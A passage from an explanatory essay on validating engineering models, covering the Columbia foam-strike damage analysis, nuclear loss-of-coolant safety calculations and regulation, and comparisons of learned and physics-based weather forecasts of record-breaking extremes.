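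The physical model's answer also depends on the tile's strength and the foam's spin. A tile 20% weaker would start to crush at 129 ft/s, barely above the 125 ft/s perpendicular component of a strike at 720 ft/s and 10 degrees. If its leading edge was swinging towards the wing, a block turning 30 times a second could damage tiles at an otherwise harmless angle. Investigators later reduced that early estimate of the spin to 18 times a second.

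### The leading edge

The fatal hole was in the leading edge, which the team assessed with a different formula, similar to Crater. Engineers had calibrated this formula in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice, 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, at carbon panels to work out how thick a panel had to be to withstand ice. Nobody had tested the panels with foam.

For a strike at 720 ft/s, Parker and colleagues list a predicted depth of 0.18 inches at 10 degrees, 0.23 inches at 15 degrees and 0.28 inches at 20 degrees. The panels were nominally 0.233 inches thick, so the formula predicted penetration at angles above about 15 degrees. An analysis of possible foam paths included one that hit the leading edge at 21 degrees.

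The team decided that this was not a problem because foam is softer and less dense than ice. This argument relied on a physical comparison rather than a bias in the formula, and the comparison was reasonable for two pieces of the same size. But the block of foam weighed more than 20 times as much as one of the ice cylinders. The slide also gives the foam's density next to the results, so the formula may already have accounted for density, which would leave only softness to justify discounting the results further. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but nobody did another analysis of the leading edge.

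The size of the foam block affects a carbon panel differently than a tile. A tile crushes wherever the pressure is too high, and a larger block does not raise the pressure. A carbon panel is a thin shell held at its edges, and it can bend until it cracks, which a formula for crater depth does not describe. The force that bends the panel is the pressure multiplied by the contact area, so a larger block pushes harder. The Southwest Research Institute calculated that a full-size block would press on about 190 square inches of a panel with a peak force of 9,150 lb.

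### The test of 7 July 2003

After the accident, many people at NASA still doubted that foam could break a carbon panel. Investigators tested this by using a nitrogen gun to fire blocks of foam at panels from other shuttles. The first carbon panel they hit, panel 6 from Discovery, developed a 5.5-inch crack but no hole. The aviation journalist Warwick quotes Board member Scott Hubbard as saying that nobody would fly with even a 3-inch crack.

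On 7 July the testers fired a 1.67 lb (0.76 kg) foam block at 777 ft/s (237 m/s) at panel 8 from Atlantis. It made a hole of about 16 by 16 inches (40 by 40 cm). Warwick reports that the testers were surprised by how much damage it did. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Foam called ‘smoking gun’ in space shuttle disaster* reports that the impact popped a lens off one of the cameras.

The test did not reproduce the accident exactly. Investigators knew only roughly where the foam had hit, and they aimed the gun to put the greatest load on the part of the panel they were assessing. They turned the barrel so that a whole edge of the block would land at once, and added 3 degrees to the angle because the block did not spin as the original foam had. The test shows that foam could have made such a hole. The evidence that it did so at panel 8 on Columbia also includes launch film, readings from sensors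 in the wing and the pattern of melting in the wreckage.

### The LS-DYNA analysis

In *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing*, Fasanella, Lyle and colleagues simulated the July test with LS-DYNA. This finite element program divides an object into many small elements and applies the laws of motion to each over very short time steps. Their model used 59,360 elements for the panel and 11,636 for the foam.

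The program's inputs were the shape of the panel, the size and speed of the block, and a description of how each material deforms and breaks. NASA measured the foam's response to rapid squeezing in a drop tower with bungee cords that sped up the falling weight. For the carbon, the team used average properties of newly made material and assumed it would fail when stretched by about 0.6%.

The simulation produced a hole of about the same size and shape as the one in the test. At 1.8 milliseconds after impact, just before the real panel began to break up, the largest deflection was 1.2 inches in both the simulation and the test. The strains at five gauges near the impact matched reasonably well. Fasanella and colleagues caution that the camera method used to measure deflection had not been fully checked, and that no simulation that assumes a flawless material can predict the exact shapes of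 the fragments.

This was not a blind prediction, since the modelers already knew about the hole. Boeing's LS-DYNA models from before the test could not have predicted a hole because they had no rule for when the carbon would fail. The Southwest Research Institute's panel model had no such rule either. The institute inferred a failure stress from the two tests on carbon panels. That stress corresponds to a strain of roughly 1%, compared with 0.6% in the later LS-DYNA model. The stiffness of the carbon was also uncertain. A 1991 report gave 4 to 10 million psi, while tests during the investigation gave 0.6 to 2.5 million.

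The physics-based models therefore needed test data as much as Crater did. *Analytical impact models and experimental test validation for the Columbia shuttle wing*, by Gwinn, Lu and colleagues, describes how experiments supplied the material properties and a check on the analysis, and how the experimenters used the analysis to choose which loads to apply.

LS-DYNA's advantage comes from its data. Crater was fitted to the depths of whole craters, which depend on the size of the projectile. The LS-DYNA model used the properties of materials, and the program calculates the effect of size. A cubic inch of foam should respond to squeezing in much the same way whether it is a separate cube or part of a large block. The samples must still represent the real material, which is harder to ensure because panels lose some mass and strength as they fly. Spaceflight Now reports that after the July test,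 Hubbard called for more data on how the carbon ages and reacts to impacts.

Codes of this kind existed in January 2003 and could handle a wider range of debris than Crater. Boeing and NASA had not approved them for damage assessment because, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, correlating their results with tests took too long. Crater gave an answer quickly, and managers expected one by 24 January. Even with approval, the codes would not have been enough, because the foam and carbon measurements that the later models needed did not yet exist. The calculation for tiles was much less demanding and could have been done years earlier using crush tests on a few cubes of material.

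### Failures of modelling and of organisation

The modelling failure was to use two formulas outside their data and then explain away results that indicated danger. A better model might not have saved the crew, because managers had made up their minds before seeing any analysis. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, which reprints part of the Board's report, recounts that on 17 January managers said they believed the strike posed no safety issue.

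Engineers and managers made three requests for images of the wing in orbit, and the programme's leaders declined to obtain any. The Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage. Boeing had just moved its Crater work from California to Houston. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but he did not consult his more experienced colleagues in California.

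Parker and colleagues stated on one slide that the flight conditions were "significantly outside of test database". On their closing slide, they left this out and wrote that a safe return was indicated, provided the remaining heat calculations showed no problem. According to the Board, nobody fully explained the assumptions and uncertainties about the leading edge to the mission managers.

Good images could have revealed the hole without any formula. The Board thought Atlantis could conceivably have reached Columbia before Columbia's supplies ran out if managers had known about the hole by the seventh day of the flight. The Board also concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

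NASA kept relying on Crater after the accident, and one of its working groups wanted to use the foam tests to validate it. The Board judged Crater inadequate and recommended that NASA instead develop and validate physics-based models, with damage thresholds that would trigger an inspection or repair. It also recommended that crews inspect the heat protection early in every mission, whatever the models predicted.

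## Reactor accidents: confidence without a full-scale test

After the loss of Columbia, investigators told NASA to replace a fitted formula with validated physics-based models. Nuclear engineers have relied on such models since the 1970s, because they must show that a reactor would survive an accident nobody can stage in a working power plant.

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. A pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, keeps its water liquid at about 300 °C by holding it at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, much of the water flashes to steam, and the reactor can lose most of its water within half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and 1% an hour later. In a reactor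 with a thermal power of 3,000 MW, that is 180 MW and then 30 MW. Emergency tanks and pumps have to refill the core before the fuel overheats.

### The limits

A US federal rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems* (eCFR), sets the limits for this accident. Plant owners must show by calculation that the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tube around the fuel, stays at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may consume at most 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The cladding's reaction with water or steam may produce at most 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the radioactivity requires.

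Hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases heat and leaves the metal brittle. The zirconium tubes that hold the fuel can then shatter when cold water reaches them. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the limits on temperature and oxidation keep the fuel rods standing in an array, which is easier to cool than a pile of rubble. It accepts that temperature and oxidation, which a computer program can calculate, are surrogates for the real aim, a core that water can cool.

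Owners can use a realistic model if they compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. Or they can use a model with features the NRC prescribes. If someone finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C), the owner must report it within 30 days. The rule adds the sizes of errors regardless of direction, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F.

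The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed replacing these limits after researchers found further ways for cladding to become brittle in this accident. NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule in 2016, and the commissioners returned it in April 2024. For now, the NRC relies on the old limits and a plant-by-plant safety check that its staff first completed in 2011 and update every year.

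### Equations and closure relations

Before engineers build or choose a model, a panel of specialists lists the phenomena in each phase of the accident. They rate each one by how much it affects the peak cladding temperature and how well it is understood. The ranking determines which experiments to run and which parts of the model need the most care, but it leaves out any phenomenon the panel didn't think of.

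The program that calculates the accident, called a system code, divides the pipes and the core into cells and applies conservation of mass, momentum and energy to the steam and water in each cell. It also keeps track of heat in the fuel. For one metre of fuel rod, a simplified heat balance is

C dT/dt = q − hP(T − Tₛ)

T is the rod's temperature, C the heat needed to warm it by one kelvin, q the heat it produces each second, P its circumference and Tₛ the temperature of the surrounding steam. The heat transfer coefficient, h, is the power that passes through each square metre of the rod's surface for every kelvin of difference between the rod and the steam.

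If the rod produces 18 kW at full power, it produces 540 W at 3%, which is roughly the decay heat a minute after shutdown. Warming the rod by one kelvin takes about 200 J, so with no cooling it warms by 2.7 K per second and goes from 600 °C to the limit in under four minutes. If steam at 130 °C flows past the rod, which is 3 cm in circumference, with h = 20 W/m²K and constant decay heat, the temperature levels off at 130 + 540/(20 × 0.03) = 1,030 °C. With h = 15 it levels off at 1,330 °C, well above the limit. A real code also includes radiation, the heat from oxidation and the gradual fall in decay heat.

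Conservation of energy determines the form of this equation but not the value of h, which depends on how fast the steam moves, how many droplets it carries and other details too fine for the cells to represent. Codes calculate h with a closure relation, a formula for a quantity that the conservation equations need but don't determine. Other closure relations give the friction between steam and water or the rate at which the mixture escapes through the break.

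Engineers fit most closure relations to separate-effects tests, which isolate one process. For example, they might blow steam and droplets past electrically heated rods and measure the heat transfer coefficient h. Like Scanlan's flutter equation for bridges, a reactor code uses fitted numbers inside mechanistic equations, but it contains many more fitted numbers.

### From a small rig to a full-size reactor

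Separate-effects tests don't show how the processes interact, so engineers also run integral tests, which stage the whole accident in a smaller system. The US government built LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test), a 50 MW reactor in Idaho, to test what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. It had roughly a fiftieth of the volume of a large plant. In the first large-break test with its nuclear core, in December 1978, water cooled the rods again within seconds, sooner than calculations had predicted. Engineers then had to work out whether temperature sensors welded to the outside of the rods had helped cool them.

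Engineers use dimensionless groups to apply results from a small system to a large one. These are unitless ratios of two effects, such as inertia and viscosity in the Reynolds number. For a pendulum, the group T√(g/L) depends only on the angle of swing. Someone who measures it on a 0.5 m pendulum can predict the period of a 10 m pendulum, or of one on the Moon, at any angle they tested, even though 10 m is far outside the range of lengths tested.

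In a reactor accident, decay heat can boil away the remaining water, and the timing of this process is important. The fraction that boils away in time t is Qt/(ME), where Q is the decay heat, M is the mass of water and E is the number of joules needed to evaporate one kilogram. If a test rig has 50 times less decay heat and 50 times less water than the plant, this fraction is the same at each moment, so this part of the accident takes as long in the rig as in the plant. Rig designers therefore often keep the plant's fluid, pressure and power-to-volume ratio.

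Scaled-down test rigs can't match the plant in every respect. A rig with the plant's full height and a fiftieth of its volume has vessels about seven times narrower, so each kilogram of water touches about seven times as much wall. Heat from the hot metal and heat losses to the room therefore affect the water far more than in the plant.

Shortening the rig makes it hard to reproduce the effects of both gravity and viscosity. The Froude number, v²/(gL), compares a flow's inertia with gravity, and the Reynolds number compares it with viscosity. At a quarter of the length, the water must move at half its speed in the plant to match the Froude number, but at four times its speed in the plant to match the Reynolds number. Designers use the ranking of phenomena to decide which dimensionless numbers to match, and they calculate the mismatches in the others, which they call scaling distortions.

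Because of these distortions, engineers test whether one code, with the same closure relations throughout, predicts the results from rigs of several sizes, rather than simply scaling up a temperature measured in one rig. They then check that the plant's important dimensionless groups fall within the range those rigs covered. Because these groups are ratios, a plant can be within the validated range even if it is much larger than anything tested. Crater, the formula for foam damage, by contrast, contained no ratio of the foam's size to the tile's thickness.

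A full-size test of one part of the reactor can expose a distortion in smaller tests. In the 1980s, German engineers built the Upper Plenum Test Facility in Mannheim, with a full-size reactor vessel and steam injection in place of a core. Emergency water has to run down a ring-shaped gap inside the vessel while steam rises through the same gap. In small vessels, the steam held the water back around much of the ring. In the full-size vessel, steam rose mainly near the broken pipe and water poured down on the far side. More water got through than the small tests implied, so their error had been on the safe side.

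### Fifty-nine runs

A realistic calculation has uncertain inputs, including the decay heat, the closure relations and the delay before the pumps start. Analysts give each input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each, run the code, and repeat. They must decide how many runs they need.

Call T₉₅ the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Each random run has a 0.95 chance of landing below it, so the chance that all n runs do is 0.95ⁿ. The highest result is at or above T₉₅ unless every run lands below. For 59 runs, the probability of this is

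1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.951

With 58 random runs, the chance that at least one falls in the top 5% of outcomes is 0.949, just short of 95%. One more run takes it past 95%, so the highest of 59 runs bounds 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941. The same arithmetic underlies the 3/n rule, which puts a 95% confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate after n tests without a failure. For 59 tests, that limit is about 5%.

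The required number of runs stays at 59 however many inputs vary and whatever their distributions, which helps when a code has dozens of uncertain inputs and each run is slow. But the highest result from 59 runs is random, and another 59 would give a different figure. An analyst who dislikes the first figure, runs a second set and reports the lower of the two maxima has only 0.951², or about 90%, confidence.

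The rule also concerns only runs of the code. It applies to the reactor if the code and its input distributions are right, but extra runs don't check either, and they can't reveal the effect of a mechanism that the code leaves out. In the fuel rod example, suppose analysts believe that h is within 10% of 20. The rod then reaches at most 1,130 °C in their runs, and every run passes, whether they do 59 or 59,000. If h can actually be 25% below 20, the real rod can reach 1,330 °C.

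### Learned models of critical heat flux

Researchers have recently tried to replace one closure relation, the formula for critical heat flux, with learned models. Boiling water normally cools a fuel rod well, but above a certain heat load, called the critical heat flux, steam blankets the surface or the film of water on it dries out, and cooling abruptly worsens. At full power, the rod in the example releases 600 kW per square metre. If h is 30,000 W/m²K during normal boiling, the surface is 20 K hotter than the water. If h drops to 1,000 W/m²K, the difference grows to 600 K.

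No theory predicts the critical heat flux reliably across all reactor conditions, so engineers use fitted formulas or a look-up table. The standard table, from 2006, lists values for an 8 mm tube at many combinations of pressure, flow rate and steam content. Engineers use correction factors to adapt the values to other shapes.

*On the prediction of critical heat flux* (2019) compared the table with two learned methods, a neural network and a random forest (an average over many decision trees). It used 1,865 measurements: 1,439 from tubes, 378 from ring-shaped channels and 48 from plates heated on one side. The researchers split the data into ten parts, trained the learned models on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used for testing. The table was marginally better on tubes, but most of the tube data had been used to build it. The learned models had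 smaller errors on the ring-shaped channels and much smaller errors on the plates.

The learned models did better than the table on the plate, a shape outside the table's range, but they had been trained on data from other plates. *On the prediction of critical heat flux* acknowledges that without those data they would probably have done as badly as the table. Each method did well on the shapes in its own data, so the comparison is little evidence of which would do better on a new shape.

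The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency set up a benchmark so that teams could test learned models on the same problem. The first phase uses the data behind the 2006 table, nearly 25,000 measurements from evenly heated tubes. This gives the table an advantage, because it is tested on points that helped determine its values, whereas a learned model can be tested on points withheld from its training.

Fuel rods in a reactor heat unevenly along their length, and *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (2025) collects published measurements taken under uneven heating for the benchmark's second phase. Reactors also hold their rods in bundles, with water flowing between them. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (2026) applies learned models to square bundles using CTF, a code that models the flow through the channels between rods. A low error on tubes would not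 by itself justify using a model for unevenly heated rods or for bundles. Some researchers address the training range directly. For example, *Predicting Critical Heat Flux with Uncertainty Quantification and Domain Generalization* (2024) applies two kinds of neural network to the problem.

Other teams combine the two kinds of model. *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) is one example, and *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) puts both hybrid and purely learned models into CTF. In the usual hybrid, an existing formula makes a first prediction and a learned part corrects it:

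prediction = formula + learned correction

The developers train the correction on the differences between the formula and the measurements.

The pendulum again shows how adding a fitted correction to a formula can help. The true period is longer than the small-swing formula gives, by 0.8% at 20 degrees, 4.0% at 45 degrees and 18% at 90 degrees. Suppose someone measures only the first two corrections and extends a straight line through them. The line gives a correction of 9.8% at 90 degrees, so the hybrid's prediction is 7% too short, compared with 15% for the formula alone. The hybrid also keeps the formula's dependence on length and gravity, so the same percentage correction works for a 10 m pendulum and on the Moon. A more flexible correction could easily have done worse at 90 degrees, because no measurements constrain it there.

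Hybrid models of critical heat flux often start from something weaker than the pendulum law, such as a fitted formula or the look-up table. Outside the tested range, both this starting prediction and the learned part of the model may therefore be extrapolating from data. The stronger physics is in the surrounding code, which conserves energy and water. If a learned closure relation gets the critical heat flux wrong, the code may still predict overheating in the wrong place or at the wrong time, but it won't create or lose energy or water.

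### What regulators accept

Regulators have started to address learned components, mostly through rules for software and models in general. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, summarise a gap assessment that the NRC published in 2024. By their account, physics-based models are expected in roles that matter for safety, and learned models present several difficulties, including conditions that drift away from the training data, rare inputs, opacity and the lack of a reference answer to test against. Their summary supports the case for their company's product, in which validated physics takes precedence over learned models.

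Idaho National Laboratory (2024) examined the question in terms of existing requirements. It compared AI with the digital control systems that plants already use, since both take in plant data, run complex software and pass the result to a system or a licensed operator. It set out to evaluate whether developers could analyse and test AI in a similar way, and warned that gaps in compliance might delay deployment.

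The NRC proposed a much broader change in July 2026. At present, an owner who changes a method of safety analysis needs approval unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would instead let owners get approval for a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks its predictions against measurements. An owner with an approved programme could then change certain models without further approval.

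The NRC argues that the current rule discourages owners from adopting more accurate methods, and that regulators of medical devices and aircraft are moving in the same direction. It calls the framework technology-neutral, so a learned closure relation could in principle qualify. But the programme would have to show that the model is credible for its intended use, and there is not yet a settled way to do that for learned models. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, from the American engineering society ASME, describes a subcommittee's work on a framework. One difficulty is making it broad enough for every field and still useful for a particular model.

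The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC independently, supports the proposal at a high level but doubts that it suits new kinds of reactor. Its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) points out that established vendors have the operating experience and test data to support such a programme, while developers of advanced reactors may not. The committee also describes the waiver of individual reviews as covering low- or medium-risk models. The NRC's chairman expects the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

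In October 2026, the NRC finalised a separate rule that lets developers use data from government demonstration reactors to support a commercial licence application. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that applicants must identify any differences between the demonstration and the commercial plant that could affect safety. For a reactor of a different size, this will involve the same kind of scaling argument as LOFT.

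### Weaknesses of the physical argument

The users of a system code choose how many cells to divide the plant into, which closure relations to use and how to represent a complicated junction. In international exercises, teams using the same code on the same experiment have obtained noticeably different answers. The US rule partly deals with this by defining an evaluation model as the whole procedure, including the assumptions, the parameter values and the treatment of inputs, so an owner can't validate a code with one set of choices and then use another for the plant without saying so.

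Critics have also challenged the experiments behind the limits. The NRC denied two petitions from Mark Leyse in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. He had argued that tests on multi-rod assemblies showed problems with parts of the criteria and models.

The standard calculation also omits a known way for fuel to escape. During the accident, cladding can balloon and burst while it is still ductile, and fuel that has been in the reactor for a long time can crumble and escape through the hole. The limits on temperature and oxidation guard against brittle failure but don't prevent this kind of escape. In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to replace them with limits on the share of rods that burst, 1% for small breaks and 10% for large ones.

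The NRC agreed that fuel would probably escape in a real accident and that current analyses leave this out. It still denied the petition in July 2025, partly because nobody had shown that the proposed limits would keep the core coolable. Its own studies predict that, at currently permitted levels of fuel use, 1 to 3% of the fuel might disperse in a large break, which the NRC considers too little to threaten cooling on a large scale. It accepts that more heavily used fuel could be a problem, and the 2026 proposal includes new requirements for it. Unlike the designers at Tacoma, who left out a mechanism without realising it, the NRC knows about the omission and has estimated its size, but the estimate is valid only for fuel within today's limits.

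The most serious reactor accidents have had causes other than a large pipe break. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and coolant drained away slowly. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed. An accurate calculation of a large pipe break would not have prevented either accident.

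The NRC's 2026 proposal comes with draft guidance that would use frequency to decide which accidents owners must analyse. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards explains that events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years would get the traditional conservative analysis. Events with frequencies between that and once in a million reactor-years would get a realistic analysis, and owners could generally ignore anything rarer. The committee considers the approach viable but warns that existing protections against unlikely events, such as a total loss of AC power, came from experience with water-cooled reactors and may not be enough for designs with new coolants.

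Operating experience is too short to confirm that an event falls below these thresholds. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule, even if an event had never happened, the record would show only that its frequency is below about 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Confirming a frequency below one in a million would take three million reactor-years without the event. Estimates that low have to come from models of how pipes crack, how equipment fails and how often extreme natural events occur.

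## Weather forecasts: learned and physics-based models on record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, unlike calculations of reactor accidents that may never happen. Forecasters can score millions of predictions a year, and learned models now often have better average scores than physics-based ones. It is less clear how well learned models perform in weather more extreme than their training data, when people most need a warning. A study published in April 2026 found that a physics-based model was still better than learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Three papers from October 2026 challenge or qualify that result.

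### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid. Forecasters produce the analysis by adjusting a recent short forecast to fit the latest observations. A program then steps this state forward in time. Like a reactor code, it applies conservation laws in each cell and uses formulas partly fitted to data for clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind. Its most detailed single forecast, HRES, uses cells about 9 km wide.

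A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, write one step of such a forecast as

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and M is the network with trained parameters θ. With a time step Δt of 6 hours, a five-day forecast applies M 20 times, using each output as the next input. A trained network runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based model.

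The learned models compared here depend on data produced with a physics-based model closely related to HRES, even when they beat HRES. They train mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a reanalysis) that ECMWF made by combining old observations with one fixed version of its physics-based model. Where nobody measured the wind, ERA5 contains that model's estimate. The learned models also start their forecasts from ERA5 or from the operational analyses that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts.

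### The April 2026 study

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi. It defined records separately for each calendar month and each cell of a 0.25-degree grid (about 28 km). A cell's August heat record, for example, is its highest ERA5 temperature in any August from 1979 to 2017. Every later August reading above that value counts as a record, so one heatwave can produce thousands of records across neighbouring cells. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

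Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than the physics-based model HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it predicts). Its advantage was largest at short lead times, and the pattern was the same in 2018. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records.

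The learned models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, while the errors of HRES grew much less. Zhang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the learned models' forecasts are implicitly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. In their view, these models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical laws still apply when a record is broken. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

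The study covered only deterministic models, which give a single value for each place and time. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models, which give a range of possible values, to have similar trouble because they are trained on the same data. Physics World reports that the team is now testing probabilistic models.

### Why a perfect mean forecast falls short

The October papers object that a good deterministic forecast should underpredict extremes, and by more as the extremes get larger. The atmosphere is chaotic, so several outcomes are possible given what forecasters know at the start. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of those outcomes.

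Suppose the temperature at some place follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster always gives the exact average of the outcomes that are still possible, and these forecasts explain 64% of the variance. Then

outcome = forecast + surprise

where the forecast has a variance of 0.64, the surprise has a variance of 0.36, and the two are unrelated. On days when the forecast is 1.92, the outcome is 1.92 on average, so the forecast has no bias. But if someone picks out days by their outcome, the hottest days will mostly be ones with a high forecast and a positive surprise. On average, the forecast supplies only 64% of the heat.

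| Outcome | Average forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 1.44 |

The shortfall grows linearly even though the forecaster has no cap on its predictions and would predict 4 whenever the starting conditions justified it. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, derive a version of this result that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the forecaster's information stays the same, raising the threshold for selecting outcomes never reduces the average shortfall. They conclude that growing underprediction alone is not evidence of a failure to extrapolate.

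This accounts for the pattern in the learned models' errors, but not for the smaller errors of HRES on the same records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes those smaller errors to HRES being a single run of a physical model, which does not shrink towards the mean. That can't be the whole explanation. If a physical model's runs were random draws from the correct distribution of outcomes, each run would equal the mean forecast plus a random deviation unrelated to that of the actual outcome. On days with an outcome of 3, these runs would average 1.92, just as the mean forecast does, but their extra scatter would give them a root-mean-square error of 1.33, compared with 1.18 for the mean forecast.

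HRES must therefore have had some other advantage over the learned models. It might predict extremes too readily, have better information at short lead times, or benefit from the data used to measure its errors. If the learned models fall short of a perfect mean forecast, a failure to extrapolate could still be part of the explanation. Wessel and colleagues' results suggest that HRES tends to forecast higher temperatures than ECMWF's other runs. On record-breaking days, it was warmer than their average more than 80% of the time, while a random run would be warmer about half the time.

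### Testing ensembles on record heat

Forecasters can use ensembles to avoid comparing a mean with a single run. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that start from slightly different conditions or include random variations. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 20%.

The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are by taking the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If a record has a 10% chance of falling each day, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, and one who always says 50% averages 0.25. On days when the record falls, however, the first forecaster scores 0.81 and the second scores 0.25. Judging forecasts only on days with extremes therefore rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's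 dilemma. The Brier score is proper, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best average score, as long as it includes days when the record does not fall.

Wessel and colleagues used proper scores to compare ECMWF's 50-member ensemble with two learned ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of its older GenCast. They checked forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead, against the operational analyses. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than ECMWF's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Both learned ensembles were also better at predicting how far temperatures would exceed the records.

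Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records that occurred were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. These percentages also come only from days when a record was set, so some records would be hotter than every member of even a perfect ensemble. In the example with 64% of the variance explained, the outcome would be above every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble on one day in 51 overall, but on almost a third of the days with an outcome of 3.

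An ensemble can also miss fewer records by predicting too much heat. WeatherNext 2 did not do this. The number of records that occurred was about 97% of the number expected from its probabilities. For ECMWF's ensemble, the figure was up to 148%, so it predicted too few records.

Weather services usually correct a physics-based ensemble statistically before they issue a forecast. Wessel and colleagues imitated this by fitting a simple regression to ECMWF forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, about the same as WeatherNext 2, but partly because it now predicted too many records. Its Brier score was 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's, which is more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement. Many of the physical model's errors on local heat were therefore systematic enough for a simple regression to remove.

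During the heatwave of July 2022, for example, the temperature in London on 19 July was higher than every member of the physics-based ECMWF ensembles issued 36 and 12 hours earlier. The learned ensembles, especially GenCast's, gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

### Further beyond the record, and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022, made two to ten days ahead on a coarser grid. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. To see how results change as records are broken by larger margins, they measured each margin in units of local variability. If a grid cell's highest August temperature typically varies by 1.5 °C from year to year, a margin of 2 means 3 °C above the August record.

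The main score covers both the probability and the size of an exceedance, and includes days when no record fell. At the record threshold, all four learned ensembles scored better than ECMWF's two days ahead, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. The advantage for heat shrank to 2–10% at ten days ahead. With the threshold at a margin of 2, the two-day advantage for heat rose to 55–62%.

This larger advantage is weak evidence about extreme heat. Only 28 readings in 2022 were that far above the record, and many of them may belong to the same heatwaves. WeatherNext 2 scored 61% better than ECMWF's ensemble over all days, but 18% worse on those 28 readings. The latter comparison again selects days by their outcome, so it can't show which ensemble is better. It does show that the overall improvement came from the many days without such heat, not from more accurate predictions of the hottest days.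 ECMWF's ensemble implied about eight times as many of these deep records as ERA5 contained, so WeatherNext 2 gained by avoiding false alarms, which is a real skill.

The results for cold were better evidence of that second skill. In forecasts made two days ahead, with a margin of 2, WeatherNext 2 averaged a score of 0.38 K on the 203 cold readings beyond the threshold, compared with 0.74 K for ECMWF's ensemble (lower is better).

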